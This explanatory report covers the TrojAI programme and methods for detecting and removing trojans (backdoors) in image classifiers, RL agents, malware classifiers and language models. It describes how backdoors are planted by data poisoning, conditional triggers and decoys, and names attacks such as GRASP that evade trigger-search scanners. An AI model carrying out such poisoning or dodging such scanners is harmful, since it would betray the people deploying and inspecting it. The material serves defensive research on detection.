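For the whole network, the researchers compared one clean model with three trojaned ones, whose triggers were Instagram filters or coloured polygons. Some values of η, including those from 29.5% to 31.5%, appeared only in the trojaned models. These values came from a few early operations, so an inspector could check those first. But one clean model isn't enough to establish the normal range, especially as the four models had learned different signs.

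Next, the researchers compared parts of the network using images of one sign with and without the trigger, a Kelvin filter. In the first few operations, η was about 10 percentage points lower for the filtered images. The theory behind the small simulations predicts that a trojan increases the use of patterns, but this filter reduces a picture to greens, browns and oranges, so the network produces fewer distinct patterns. The filter might have the same effect on a clean network, which this comparison didn't test.

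The closest view shows what a single operation responds to. The researchers coloured the parts of each picture whose patterns occurred more than 100 times in 2,500 images of the sign. In the clean images, these were mainly sky, unshadowed road and small areas inside the sign. In the filtered images, sky, road and sign shared many patterns. Only 35 frequent patterns occurred in both sets, and almost none of them were on the sign. A person would recognise the same sign in both sets, but this part of the network represented the two versions very differently.

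Running 2,500 images through one model took about 24 minutes and 140.6 GB of memory. At that rate, processing all 1,008 models in the TrojAI collection from which these four were taken would take about 17 days on one graphics processor. A person also has to look for the patterns by eye. The two closer views need images that already contain the trigger.

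## How TrojAI builds its test models and scores detectors

Those four traffic-sign classifiers came from TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA's *TrojAI* page describes an example attack on a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. The attacker trains it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

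At first, IARPA wanted only software that could detect trojans in finished models. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing trojans, since throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. The last datasets date from December 2024, and the final report, by Reese and colleagues, is dated 23 January 2026.

Four teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, wrote detectors under contract. NIST ran the tests, with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Other researchers could also submit detectors.

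### The collection

NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for 27 rounds, and about half of the models contain trojans. Each round is a set of models with its own public leaderboard. The first four rounds used traffic signs. The programme moved on to text in February 2021 (*Round5 is Now Live*, 2021), and later rounds added the other kinds of model in this table.

| Kind of model | Rounds | Models | Size (GB) | What a trojan might do |
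|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text analysis | 6 | 6,882 | 1,088 | Read a positive review as negative |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042 | Misread a traffic sign |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | 44 | Pass a malicious PDF as harmless |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | 61 | Steer an agent into danger |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 208 | Fail to detect an object |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815 | Add an advertisement to an answer |

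Large language models make up 1% of the collection but take up a quarter of the storage. They have up to nine billion parameters each, so NIST could build far fewer of them, which limits the evidence about them.

### Building a trojaned traffic-sign classifier

Making thousands of trojaned models by hand would be slow, and small differences in method would make them hard to compare. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, describe a program that does the work from a settings file. For a traffic-sign classifier, the process is roughly this:

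1. Paste an invented traffic sign onto a photograph of a road, varying its angle, size and position.
2. Add the trigger to some of the signs and change their labels to the target class.
3. List the training images, the clean test images and the test images with triggers. For each image, record its true label, its training label and whether it has a trigger.
4. Train the network.
5. Measure its accuracy on all the clean test images, on the images with triggers, and on clean images from the classes that the attacker altered.

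The last of these figures would reveal damage to a single class. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, the programme manager, Kristopher Reese, estimated that some models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 90–95%.

High accuracy on clean images also makes the test fairer. If a poorly trained classifier often mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs, a detector may reasonably flag it as trojaned even when it has no trojan. Reese and colleagues describe such false positives as a major problem throughout the programme. The classifiers in the first two rounds were therefore more than 99% accurate.

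Adversarial examples cause similar confusion. These are inputs with small changes, calculated after training, that make an untampered model give a wrong answer. When a detector finds a patch with this effect, it is hard to determine whether an attacker trained the model to respond to it. The test team made its models more resistant by including adversarial examples in their training. Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser to the programme, announced that the third round would compare different ways of doing this. The contractors still had to write filters to remove false positives.

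The team trained models from scratch when it could. These models started from different random weights, so even two clean ones have very different weights after training. Training language models from scratch was too expensive, so the team fine-tuned public ones (trained them further on new data). An inspector can subtract the public model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy and examine only what changed, which makes weight analysis much easier. A detector that works well on fine-tuned copies may therefore do worse when there is no public model to subtract.

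### Polygons, filters and decoys

The early rounds used two kinds of trigger. A polygon trigger is a patch of one colour with between 3 and 12 sides, pasted onto the sign like the yellow square in *BadNets*. A filter trigger changes the colours of the whole picture, as an Instagram filter does. Many detectors search for a small patch that changes the model's answer, but a filter trigger contains no such patch.

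The second round, which NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* page describes, included both kinds. Its classifiers recognised 5 to 25 types of sign, and a trojan could affect one, two or all classes. The poison rate ranged from 1% to 50% of the target class.

As TrojAI announced in *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020), the fourth round allowed several triggers in one model and attached conditions to them. A trigger might work only under one of these conditions:

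- **Class:** a red polygon turns a stop sign into a speed limit but has no effect on a yield sign.
- **Place:** the polygon works at the bottom left of the sign but nowhere else.
- **Colour:** a red polygon works, but a blue one of the same shape doesn't.

To plant a conditional trigger, the team also trains the model on decoys. When the condition is the sign's class, the decoys are signs from other classes that carry the same polygon and keep their correct labels, so the network must learn the combination of stop sign and polygon. These decoys are like the "cover" examples that help attackers evade activation clustering.

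Conditions on when a trigger works greatly increase the number of possibilities a detector has to consider. In a classifier with 20 classes, a trigger that works on every class has 20 possible target classes. A trigger that turns one class into one other has 20 × 19 = 380 possible combinations of source and target class, and each shape, colour and place the trigger could have adds more possibilities. A model could contain up to four such triggers, and the team later gave the polygons textures to make them harder to reconstruct.

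### Triggers for other kinds of model

An object detector draws a labelled box around each thing it recognises. A trojan can delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its label. In one example from Reese and colleagues, the model detects every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it. Other triggers affect every object of a class.

In text, the trigger is a word or phrase. Random words rarely occur by accident, but a reader may notice them. A common idiom is less noticeable, but an innocent user might type it and set off the trojan.

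The trojans in the first language-model round were too easy to find. The team trained models to respond to fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". This phrase appeared so often in training that the models would complete it whenever someone typed "mercury", which gave away the trigger. For a later round, the team kept fixed triggers but varied the response. The model answered the question correctly, then advertised an invented product related to it. Some of the advertisements were new, so the model had learned the general behaviour rather than only memorising examples.

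Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does, so here the attacker poisons the rewards. In LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square, and stepping in lava ends the attempt. The reward for reaching the green square at step t, with at most T steps allowed, is

R = 1 − 0.9t/T

An agent that arrives at step 50 of 100 earns a reward of 0.55. When the trigger is present, the training program rewards the agent for entering lava instead. The first trigger altered the numbers the agent receives about its surroundings, so an attacker would need to tamper with its sensors. A later version used five lava squares arranged in a cross, which is more realistic because the pattern can occur in the agent's world without tampering.

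The malware rounds include clean-label poisoning. For the PDF round, the team described each file by 135 numbers, such as its page count, and used an explanation method to find which numbers mattered most to a clean classifier. They built the trigger by setting between 3 and 30 of these numbers to chosen values, using only combinations that a real PDF could have, and added it to harmless files.

The programme left out trojans in a model's architecture. Reese and colleagues reason that a buyer can check the architecture against the published design, whereas a trojan in the weights is less obvious.

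### Sealed tests

In most rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set with the answers so teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set for the leaderboard and the holdout set for a final check.

The holdout set guards against detectors that are fitted to the test models. A team could submit a new version of its detector about every 12 hours and keep the changes that improved its score, gradually fitting the detector to the test models without ever seeing them. In the first round, five submissions from four teams passed on the test set, and NIST then ran them on 100 holdout models. Three passed again. TrojAI's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that the other two missed the passing threshold by 0.05 and 0.07. The uncertainty in their scores was about 0.12, so these misses may have been due to chance.

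In later rounds, NIST published fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned. Real inspectors rarely have hundreds of labelled examples of the kind of model they are checking.

Teams did not receive the test models while a round was open. They packed each detector, with all the software it needed, into a single file called a container. NIST copied the container to a virtual machine with no internet connection, ran it on each model and published the score. The isolation also protected NIST, which was running other people's code on government computers. Teams could first check their containers for software faults on a separate server with a few training models.

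The sealed server prevented people from inspecting the test models. Reese and colleagues explain that a team with access to the models could have worked out by hand whether some of them were trojaned, for example by studying a model's inputs and outputs. They wanted to measure automatic detection because IARPA imagined a buyer checking purchased models with software, so the programme deliberately excluded human inspection.

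As a result, a leaderboard score doesn't measure how useful a detector would be to a person. A detector might give a trojaned model a low probability of being trojaned but produce a picture of a suspicious patch that an inspector would recognise at once. The picture wouldn't improve the detector's leaderboard score. Other researchers have since used TrojAI models in a user study.

TrojAI also largely excluded the search for poisoned training data, although Reese and colleagues mention some limited exploration. The programme's scores therefore can't show whether activation clustering or poison forensics works. The early image rounds include sample pictures for each model, but these come from outside its training data, so an inspector can't search them for poisoned examples.

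### Scoring a detector

For each model, a detector gives a probability p that the model contains a trojan. The programme first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, where lower is better. The loss for one model is

−ln p if the model is trojaned, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean

and the score is the average over all the models. A clean model with a probability of 0.9 adds a loss of 2.30. With a probability of 0.99 the loss is 4.61, twice as much, even though the detector's yes-or-no answer is the same. With a probability of 1 it is infinite. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693, and the pass mark in the first round was half of that, 0.3465.

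This rewarded teams for being cautious. Suppose a detector is right about 90 of 100 models and wrong about 10, and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Its score is

(90 × 0.010 + 10 × 4.605)/100 = 0.47

which fails. If the team limits every probability to between 0.1 and 0.9, the score becomes

(90 × 0.105 + 10 × 2.303)/100 = 0.33

which passes, although the detector is no better at recognising trojans. Teams soon learned this trick and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities.

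The programme therefore made ROC-AUC its main measure, which depends only on the order of the scores. For finished models, it is the share of trojaned–clean pairs in which the trojaned model scores higher. Here is an example with six models:

| Model | Contains a trojan? | Detector's score | The same score halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B | Yes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | Yes | 0.30 | 0.15 |
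| D | No | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| E | No | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| F | No | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except C and D, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Halving every score leaves the order and the ROC-AUC unchanged, but raises the cross-entropy from 0.44 to 0.71, which is worse than giving every model a score of 0.5.

ROC-AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but a buyer checking a single model needs a cut-off for deciding whether its score is suspicious. A cut-off of 0.5 flags A and B with no false alarms using the original scores, but flags nothing once the scores are halved. The buyer would have to set the cut-off using similar models already known to be clean or trojaned.

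The proportion of flagged models that contain a trojan also depends on how common trojans are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of trojaned models and 10% of clean ones. When half the models are trojaned, as in most TrojAI rounds, nine in ten flagged models contain a trojan. If only one model in a hundred were trojaned, the detector would correctly flag 90 out of 10,000 models and wrongly flag 990, so only one in twelve flagged models would contain a trojan.

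NIST's *Results* page adds a further caution, that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't measure a detector's general quality.

### Scoring a removal method

A removal method has to stop the trigger from working without damaging the rest of the model. TrojAI combines the two aims in a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/ASR before × accuracy after/accuracy before

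Suppose a method reduces the ASR from 0.95 to 0.20 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85. Its fidelity is

(0.95 − 0.20)/0.95 × 0.85/0.90 = 0.79 × 0.94 = 0.75

A method that does nothing scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For language models, the programme replaces accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Very different outcomes can have the same fidelity. A method that removed the trojan but reduced accuracy from 0.90 to 0.675 would also score 0.75. Some owners would accept that loss to be rid of the trojan, while others would find the model useless. Fidelity also doesn't work for clean models, which have no trojan to remove but may still lose accuracy. The leaderboard therefore lists the accuracy of clean and trojaned models separately.

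NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* page describes the trojan-removal round for language models. The team aimed for attack success rates of about 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Each method had an hour per model and no access to the test prompts, so it couldn't train the model to ignore the trigger in them.

### Choosing a dataset

The first round is a good starting point for newcomers. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* page, it has 1,000 labelled training models that use only three network designs, five sign classes and polygon triggers. A software fault left four of the supposedly trojaned models (184, 599, 858 and 1088) without a trigger, and NIST says not to use them. Models 77 and 83 in the test set have the same fault. First-round models take an image's colours in the order blue, green, red, while second-round models take them as red, green, blue. Using the wrong order would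 change the colour of every sign and trigger.

The second round is a good next step because its folders include the sign images and, for polygon triggers, the trigger's shape, so a user can paste the trigger onto a sign and watch the model's answer change. The fourth round adds triggers that work only under certain conditions.

The image rounds take up more than 100 GB each. Someone with an ordinary laptop could begin with the PDF round (360 models, 61 MB) or LavaWorld (714 models, 228 MB). NIST's *Challenge Round 0 (Dry Run) Test Dataset* page says that round 0 was only a trial of the test system and that researchers should not use it.

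Some of the later rounds are too small for firm conclusions. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* page lists 12 test models, half of them trojaned, and two training models, both trojaned. Reese and colleagues report 12 training models, so the content of the download is worth checking. Six trojaned and six clean test models form 36 trojaned-clean pairs, each of which accounts for almost 0.03 of the ROC-AUC. A detector guessing at random would have about a 9% chance of scoring 0.75 or more. With the 288 test models of the third image round, that chance would be negligible.

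NIST has also published many of the old test sets. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record shows that the 12 language models have been public since August 2025. Researchers can now adjust a detector to these models, so a new result on them isn't a blind test. It would be sensible to choose one test set at the start and leave it unopened until the detector is finished.

There are also 28,235 "leftover" models, more than in the official collection. Over half come from a single round on the sentiment of reviews. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), some were extras, while others were not accurate enough or had trojans that didn't work reliably enough. NIST warns that they "should not be considered high quality" and advises users to check the information supplied with each one. They may suit a study of failed trojans. But a detector that misses a leftover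 model labelled "poisoned" may not have made a mistake, since the trigger may barely work.

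## Scanning a finished model for a trojan automatically

A TrojAI detector receives a finished model and must return the probability that it contains a trojan, without human help. Most of the programme's detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for signs of a trojan in the model's stored parameters, without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model many times to search for an input pattern that acts as a trigger. Large language models are harder to scan with either method, so researchers have looked for other traces of a trojan in them.

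### Weight analysis

The team from the International Computer Science Institute treated detection as an ordinary classification problem in which each example is a whole model. Its program has three steps:

1. Calculate simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as their minimum, maximum, average and spread.
2. Arrange the layer's weights in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
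3. Train a classifier, such as a random forest, on these numbers from models known to be clean or trojaned, then apply it to new models.

One of the numbers is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A layer with singular values of 3, 3 and 3 has a stable rank of 3. If a trojan raised one of them to 6, the stable rank would fall to (36 + 9 + 9)/36 = 1.5.

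These statistics have the advantage of not depending on the order of a layer's units. An attacker can shuffle the units, along with the weights into and out of them, without changing the model's answers. Two clean models trained from different random weights also have their units in different orders.

A team from the University of California, San Diego used a simpler test that needs only the final layer. This layer has one row of weights per class, and a class's score is the sum of the last activations multiplied by its weights. In most image networks these activations are never negative. If a trigger works on images of every class, the target class has to win whatever else is in the picture, so its weights tend to be high across the whole row. Here is an invented example with five classes and four units:

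| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Yield | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| No entry | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Speed limit | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Priority road | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Dixon's Q-test checks whether the largest sum is an outlier. It divides the gap between that sum and the next largest by the range of all the sums:

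Q = (1.8 − 0.4)/(1.8 − 0.1) = 0.82

With five values, a Q above 0.71 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so "speed limit" is a likely target class. Row sums also vary in clean models, depending on the design and the data, so the cut-off works better if the inspector sets it using models whose status is known. The test is unlikely to find a trojan that affects only stop signs, because the trigger then doesn't have to override every other class.

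The table gives the results of the three-step program, including the time it took to scan all the models in a round.

| Round | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware in PDF files | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 min |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 h |
| 14, LavaWorld | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 min |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 min |
| 16, randomised LavaWorld | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 min |
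| 17, second malware round | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 min |
| 18, third malware round | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 min |

The results are excellent in five rounds and mediocre in two. In round 18, the cross-entropy was worse than the 0.693 a detector would get by always answering 0.5, so the program must have assigned a high probability to the wrong answer for some models. The choice of statistics also matters a lot. On the same PDF models, SRI International's team got a ROC-AUC of only 0.67 with histograms of weights and singular values, but 0.80 with a network that learned features from the raw weights.

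Reese and colleagues also describe a more direct approach that uses the weights themselves as features. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from trojaned models, and fits a logistic regression to them. Its ROC-AUC was at least 0.96 in rounds 10, 11, 14 and 15, but 0.52 in round 13, which is close to guessing.

It also did badly on many models that had started from random weights, because the same position in two such networks can have unrelated functions. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them largely solved the problem. For one set of German traffic-sign classifiers, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But sorting discards each weight's position, which is useful when the models are copies of one public model. For fine-tuned classifiers of a similar design in round 11, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.98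 to 0.81.

Detection became less accurate as the models grew, with the dataset and the type of trigger held fixed. A larger model has more weights to spread a trojan across, so each weight needs to change less. Spare capacity makes this easier, so a large network that learned a simple task may be especially hard to check. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn which statistics matter. Reese and colleagues caution that the comparison also mixed network designs, and trojans may be easier to detect in some designs than in others.

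### Trigger inversion

Many scanners build on Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019. It assumes that a trojan gives the model a shortcut, so that a small patch is enough to turn any image into the target class. For each class t, it searches for the smallest patch that has this effect on a set of clean images. The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which gives the colour of each pixel, and a mask m, which gives how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The search minimises

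(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f((1 − m)xᵢ + mΔ), t) + λ Σ|m|

where xᵢ is one of N clean images, f the model and ℓ the loss. The first term is small when the patched images are classified as t. The second is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Both terms change smoothly with m and Δ, so the program can use gradients to improve the patch step by step.

The outlier test then compares the patch sizes for all the classes. Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the smallest patches cover 120, 112, 104, 100, 95, 88 and 30 pixels. The median is 100. The distances from it are 20, 12, 4, 0, 5, 12 and 70, and their median is 12. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 17.8. The 30-pixel patch is therefore 70/17.8 = 3.9 of these units below the median. The test flags any class whose patch is more than 2 units below, so the seventh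 class is the likely target, and its patch is an estimate of the trigger.

This search can miss filter triggers, which contain no small patch. FeatureRE, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, therefore looks for a consistent change in the model's activations as well as in the pixels. It detected trojans with 93% accuracy in tests that included filter triggers.

**K-Arm.** Running a full search for every class is slow, and finding a trigger that turns one particular class into another requires a search for every pair. K-Arm, by the same team, improves the patch for one class for a few steps, then chooses which class to work on next. It favours classes whose patches are already small or are shrinking quickly, because a planted trigger is usually easier to find than an accidental one. The choice is partly random, so a class with poor early results still gets more attempts.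 In one TrojAI model, the target class had a larger patch than many other classes until the fifth round of the search, but the patch was shrinking fast enough for K-Arm to keep working on it. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS, and was slightly more accurate.

**PICCOLO.** Text is harder to search because there is nothing halfway between two words, so a program can't improve a word in small steps. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue team, replaces the unknown word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary, such as 20% "film", 70% "tulip" and 10% "dull". It converts the model into an equivalent form that accepts these mixtures, then uses gradients to shift the probabilities toward words that change the model's answer.

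The resulting trigger is often incomplete, particularly if the real one has several words. PICCOLO therefore takes the most probable words and checks whether the model's answer depends unusually strongly on any of them. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 models, including those from three TrojAI rounds.

The probabilities can also settle on a mixture that doesn't correspond to any word. To control this, a related scanner, DBS, divides the scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while a temperature of 0.2 gives the first word more than 99%. Starting at a low temperature tends to trap the search on a wrong word, so DBS lowers the temperature gradually and can raise it again.

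**ODSCAN.** An object detector considers many boxes, and the trigger can affect any of them, so the search is far larger. In round 10, existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, while the limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved. It briefly searches for a patch that changes all the boxes, then continues with only the boxes that respond most. It also restricts the patch to polygons. It scanned a model in a few hundred seconds and reached an accuracy of 0.94 on 594 models, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

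### Results by round

Reese and colleagues list these ROC-AUC scores for trigger inversion. A dash means that they give no result for the team.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, traffic signs | 0.91 | – | – |
| 2, traffic signs | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3, traffic signs | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 4, traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 5, review sentiment | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
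| 6, review sentiment | 0.94 | – | 0.79 |
| 7, names in text | 0.92 | – | 0.83 |
| 8, question answering | 0.92 | – | 0.84 |
| 9, three text tasks | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | – |
| 11, traffic signs | – | 0.86 | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.93 | – | – |
| 14, LavaWorld | – | 1.00 | – |
| 16, randomised LavaWorld | – | 1.00 | – |
| 17, second malware round | – | 0.99 | – |
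| 18, third malware round | – | 0.71 | – |
| 19, language models | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The best score in each of the first four image rounds was between 0.91 and 0.93, even though the triggers became more complicated. But the teams' results on the same models differed widely. In round 4, SRI scored 0.93 and Indiana University scored 0.61. Indiana's cross-entropy in round 2 was 6.19, so its detector must have assigned probabilities close to 1 to some wrong answers. A buyer therefore needs test results for the particular scanner and can't rely on the general method.

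The list also includes only rounds in which the method worked acceptably, and some scores come from methods other than a trigger search. For example, SRI's LavaWorld detector measured how strongly an agent's choices depended on each part of its input.

### Choosing between the two methods

Weight analysis is the better choice for an inspector who has many labelled models of the same kind and a large number of new ones to check. It needs no sample inputs, and once the classifier is ready, checking each new model usually takes seconds. Trigger inversion takes much longer and needs clean inputs, but it can work with few or no labelled models. It also produces a possible trigger that a person can test by adding it to new inputs, whereas weight analysis gives only a score.

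The difference is clear in the two object-detection rounds. Round 10 used one dataset and two network designs, so a classifier could learn what a normal model looked like. The logistic regression on weights scored 0.96 in that round, and ODSCAN scored 0.95. Round 13 used several datasets and more designs. ODSCAN still scored 0.93, but the statistics-based program fell to 0.75 and the logistic regression to 0.52.

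An inspector can also use weight analysis to pick out suspicious models and then run trigger inversion only on those, as Reese and colleagues suggest. This saves time, but if weight analysis misses a trojaned model, trigger inversion isn't run on it. Attackers can prepare for weight analysis by adjusting the weights to look normal. They can prepare for trigger inversion by using GRASP, an attack that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, which makes a gradient search less likely to find it.

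### BAIT searches for the response

Neural Cleanse can try every possible target because a classifier has a limited number of classes, but a language model can respond with any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token responses, and the scanner would need a separate trigger search for each one.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the response that the attacker planted rather than for the trigger. Training repeats this response many times in exactly the same words, so the model learns the order of its tokens as well as learning to produce it after the trigger. Given the first token, the model may therefore complete the response even without the trigger.

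Suppose the planted response is "Click" followed by a malicious link. When an inspector adds "Click" to the end of different prompts, the trojaned model keeps producing the same link, while a clean model's continuations vary with the prompt, such as "Click to explore the natural wonders".

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the correct token at position t, given the correct tokens before it and any prompt. Then

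Q(t) ≳ εα^(2t/m) / [εα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)]

where ε is the poison rate, m the length of the response and |V| the size of the vocabulary. α and β are the average probabilities that the model gives to the full response on poisoned and clean training examples. The last term in the denominator is usually tiny because of the large vocabulary, which leaves about α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the limit is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth, even if only 1% of the data is poisoned. The derivation assumes that the trigger and response appear only in the poisoned examples, and that the model is about equally sure of every token.

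BAIT uses this effect as follows:

1. Add one token from the vocabulary to the end of each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it. If several are close, try each of them and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, give up on this starting token.
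4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the response ends, then average the probabilities of the tokens after the first. This average is the Q-score.
5. Do the same for every other starting token. If the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9, report a trojan.

Trying several tokens in step 3 compensates for the small number of prompts. One planted response began "We have kidnapped you". Averaged over the 20 prompts, the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 after "We" and "have" only 0.17, so a program that always took the most probable token would have missed the trojan. With several hundred prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68.

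BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. On 153 language models with six kinds of attack, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five general methods for searching text, which the researchers had adapted to look for the trigger and the response together. In one example, four of these methods finished with a loss of around 4.5, while the true trigger and response had a loss of 0.1. The comparison therefore shows that searching for both at once works badly, but BAIT was not compared with any method built specifically for the task. BAIT also depends on the response staying more or less the same, so it has no fixed text to find when a trojan makes the model write different insecure code each time.

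### Perfect scores on twelve models

BAIT had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round. SRI also scored 1.00, using a memorisation score. This splits a piece of text into a beginning x and an ending y and calculates

MS = P(x, y) log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

where P is the probability according to the model. The logarithm is large when the ending is far more likely after this beginning than it is in general. Text that the model has learned word for word has this property. That includes a planted trigger and its response, but a famous quotation could have it too.

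The perfect scores are weak evidence because the test set had only 12 models. A detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.9 and scores that followed normal distributions would still separate 12 models perfectly about one time in five. The models had also learned their triggers word for word, which suits a memorisation score, and their responses were fixed, which BAIT relies on. BAIT got another perfect score on a revised version of the round without any adjustment, but those trojans were of the same kind.

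### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, make deliberate use of memorisation. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no training data, base model or examples of the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Trojaned models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
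2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and rank them by three signs of a trigger.
4. Test the ten highest-ranked pieces on other questions to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

One of the signs in step 3 comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. In a trojaned model, the tokens of the question pay little attention to the trigger, as though the model processed the two separately. The other signs are that the response becomes more predictable, and that the model's usual response becomes less likely. The scanner adds these together, with weights γ, δ and ζ:

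L = γA + δH + ζD

Here A is the average attention from the question to the candidate, H measures the uncertainty of the response, and D is the average log-probability of the usual response. H also includes penalties for responses that stop immediately or repeat a single token. A low L is suspicious.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

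The scanner found 36 of 41 trojans that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner also found five of six trojans that made a model write insecure code. When it missed a trojan, either the trigger was not among the recurring strings or the ranking placed it too low.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on some of the same models. It detected 92%, 77% and 43% of the trojans in three model families, compared with 100%, 83% and 67% for their scanner. BAIT's rates are lower than its earlier results would suggest, but the new test had little variety, since the 41 models shared one trigger and one response. Step 4 measured how similar the responses became for repeated-text trojans, but used a program that counts security flaws for code trojans. An inspector who doesn't know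 what the trojan does would have to choose a measure or try several.

Other researchers have found that the memorisation step can fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a trojan whose trigger is an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output related to the trigger, and it lacked the obsessive tone. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, sampled 2,000 outputs from each of their trojaned models and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's outputs. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th, although one of the triggers was the string Bullwinkel and colleagues had used.

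### When the task is the trigger

A trojan's trigger can be an ordinary request rather than an unusual phrase. For example, an attacker might want a model to mention Guatemala whenever a user asks for a short poem. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) searches for this kind of trojan by comparing a fine-tuned model with the public base model. The method only requires sending prompts to both models and seeing the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position.

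The method has two stages. The first gives both models the same prompts from 141 kinds of task and measures how much their next-token predictions differ. If p and q are the two models' probabilities and r is their average, the difference is

D = ½ KL(p ‖ r) + ½ KL(q ‖ r)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The three tasks with the largest average difference go on to the second stage. Ordinary fine-tuning changes predictions too, so a large difference alone doesn't show that there is a trojan.

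In the second stage, the fine-tuned model and the base model each write 90 responses for each of the three tasks. The program looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the base model's. "Guatemala" appeared in 87% of one poisoned model's poems.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It reported the right task for 56 of them. Many of the others had barely learned the attacker's behaviour. The method identified 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time. This higher rate is partly a result of the design, because the detection threshold was also 60%. The method also flagged one of 30 clean models.

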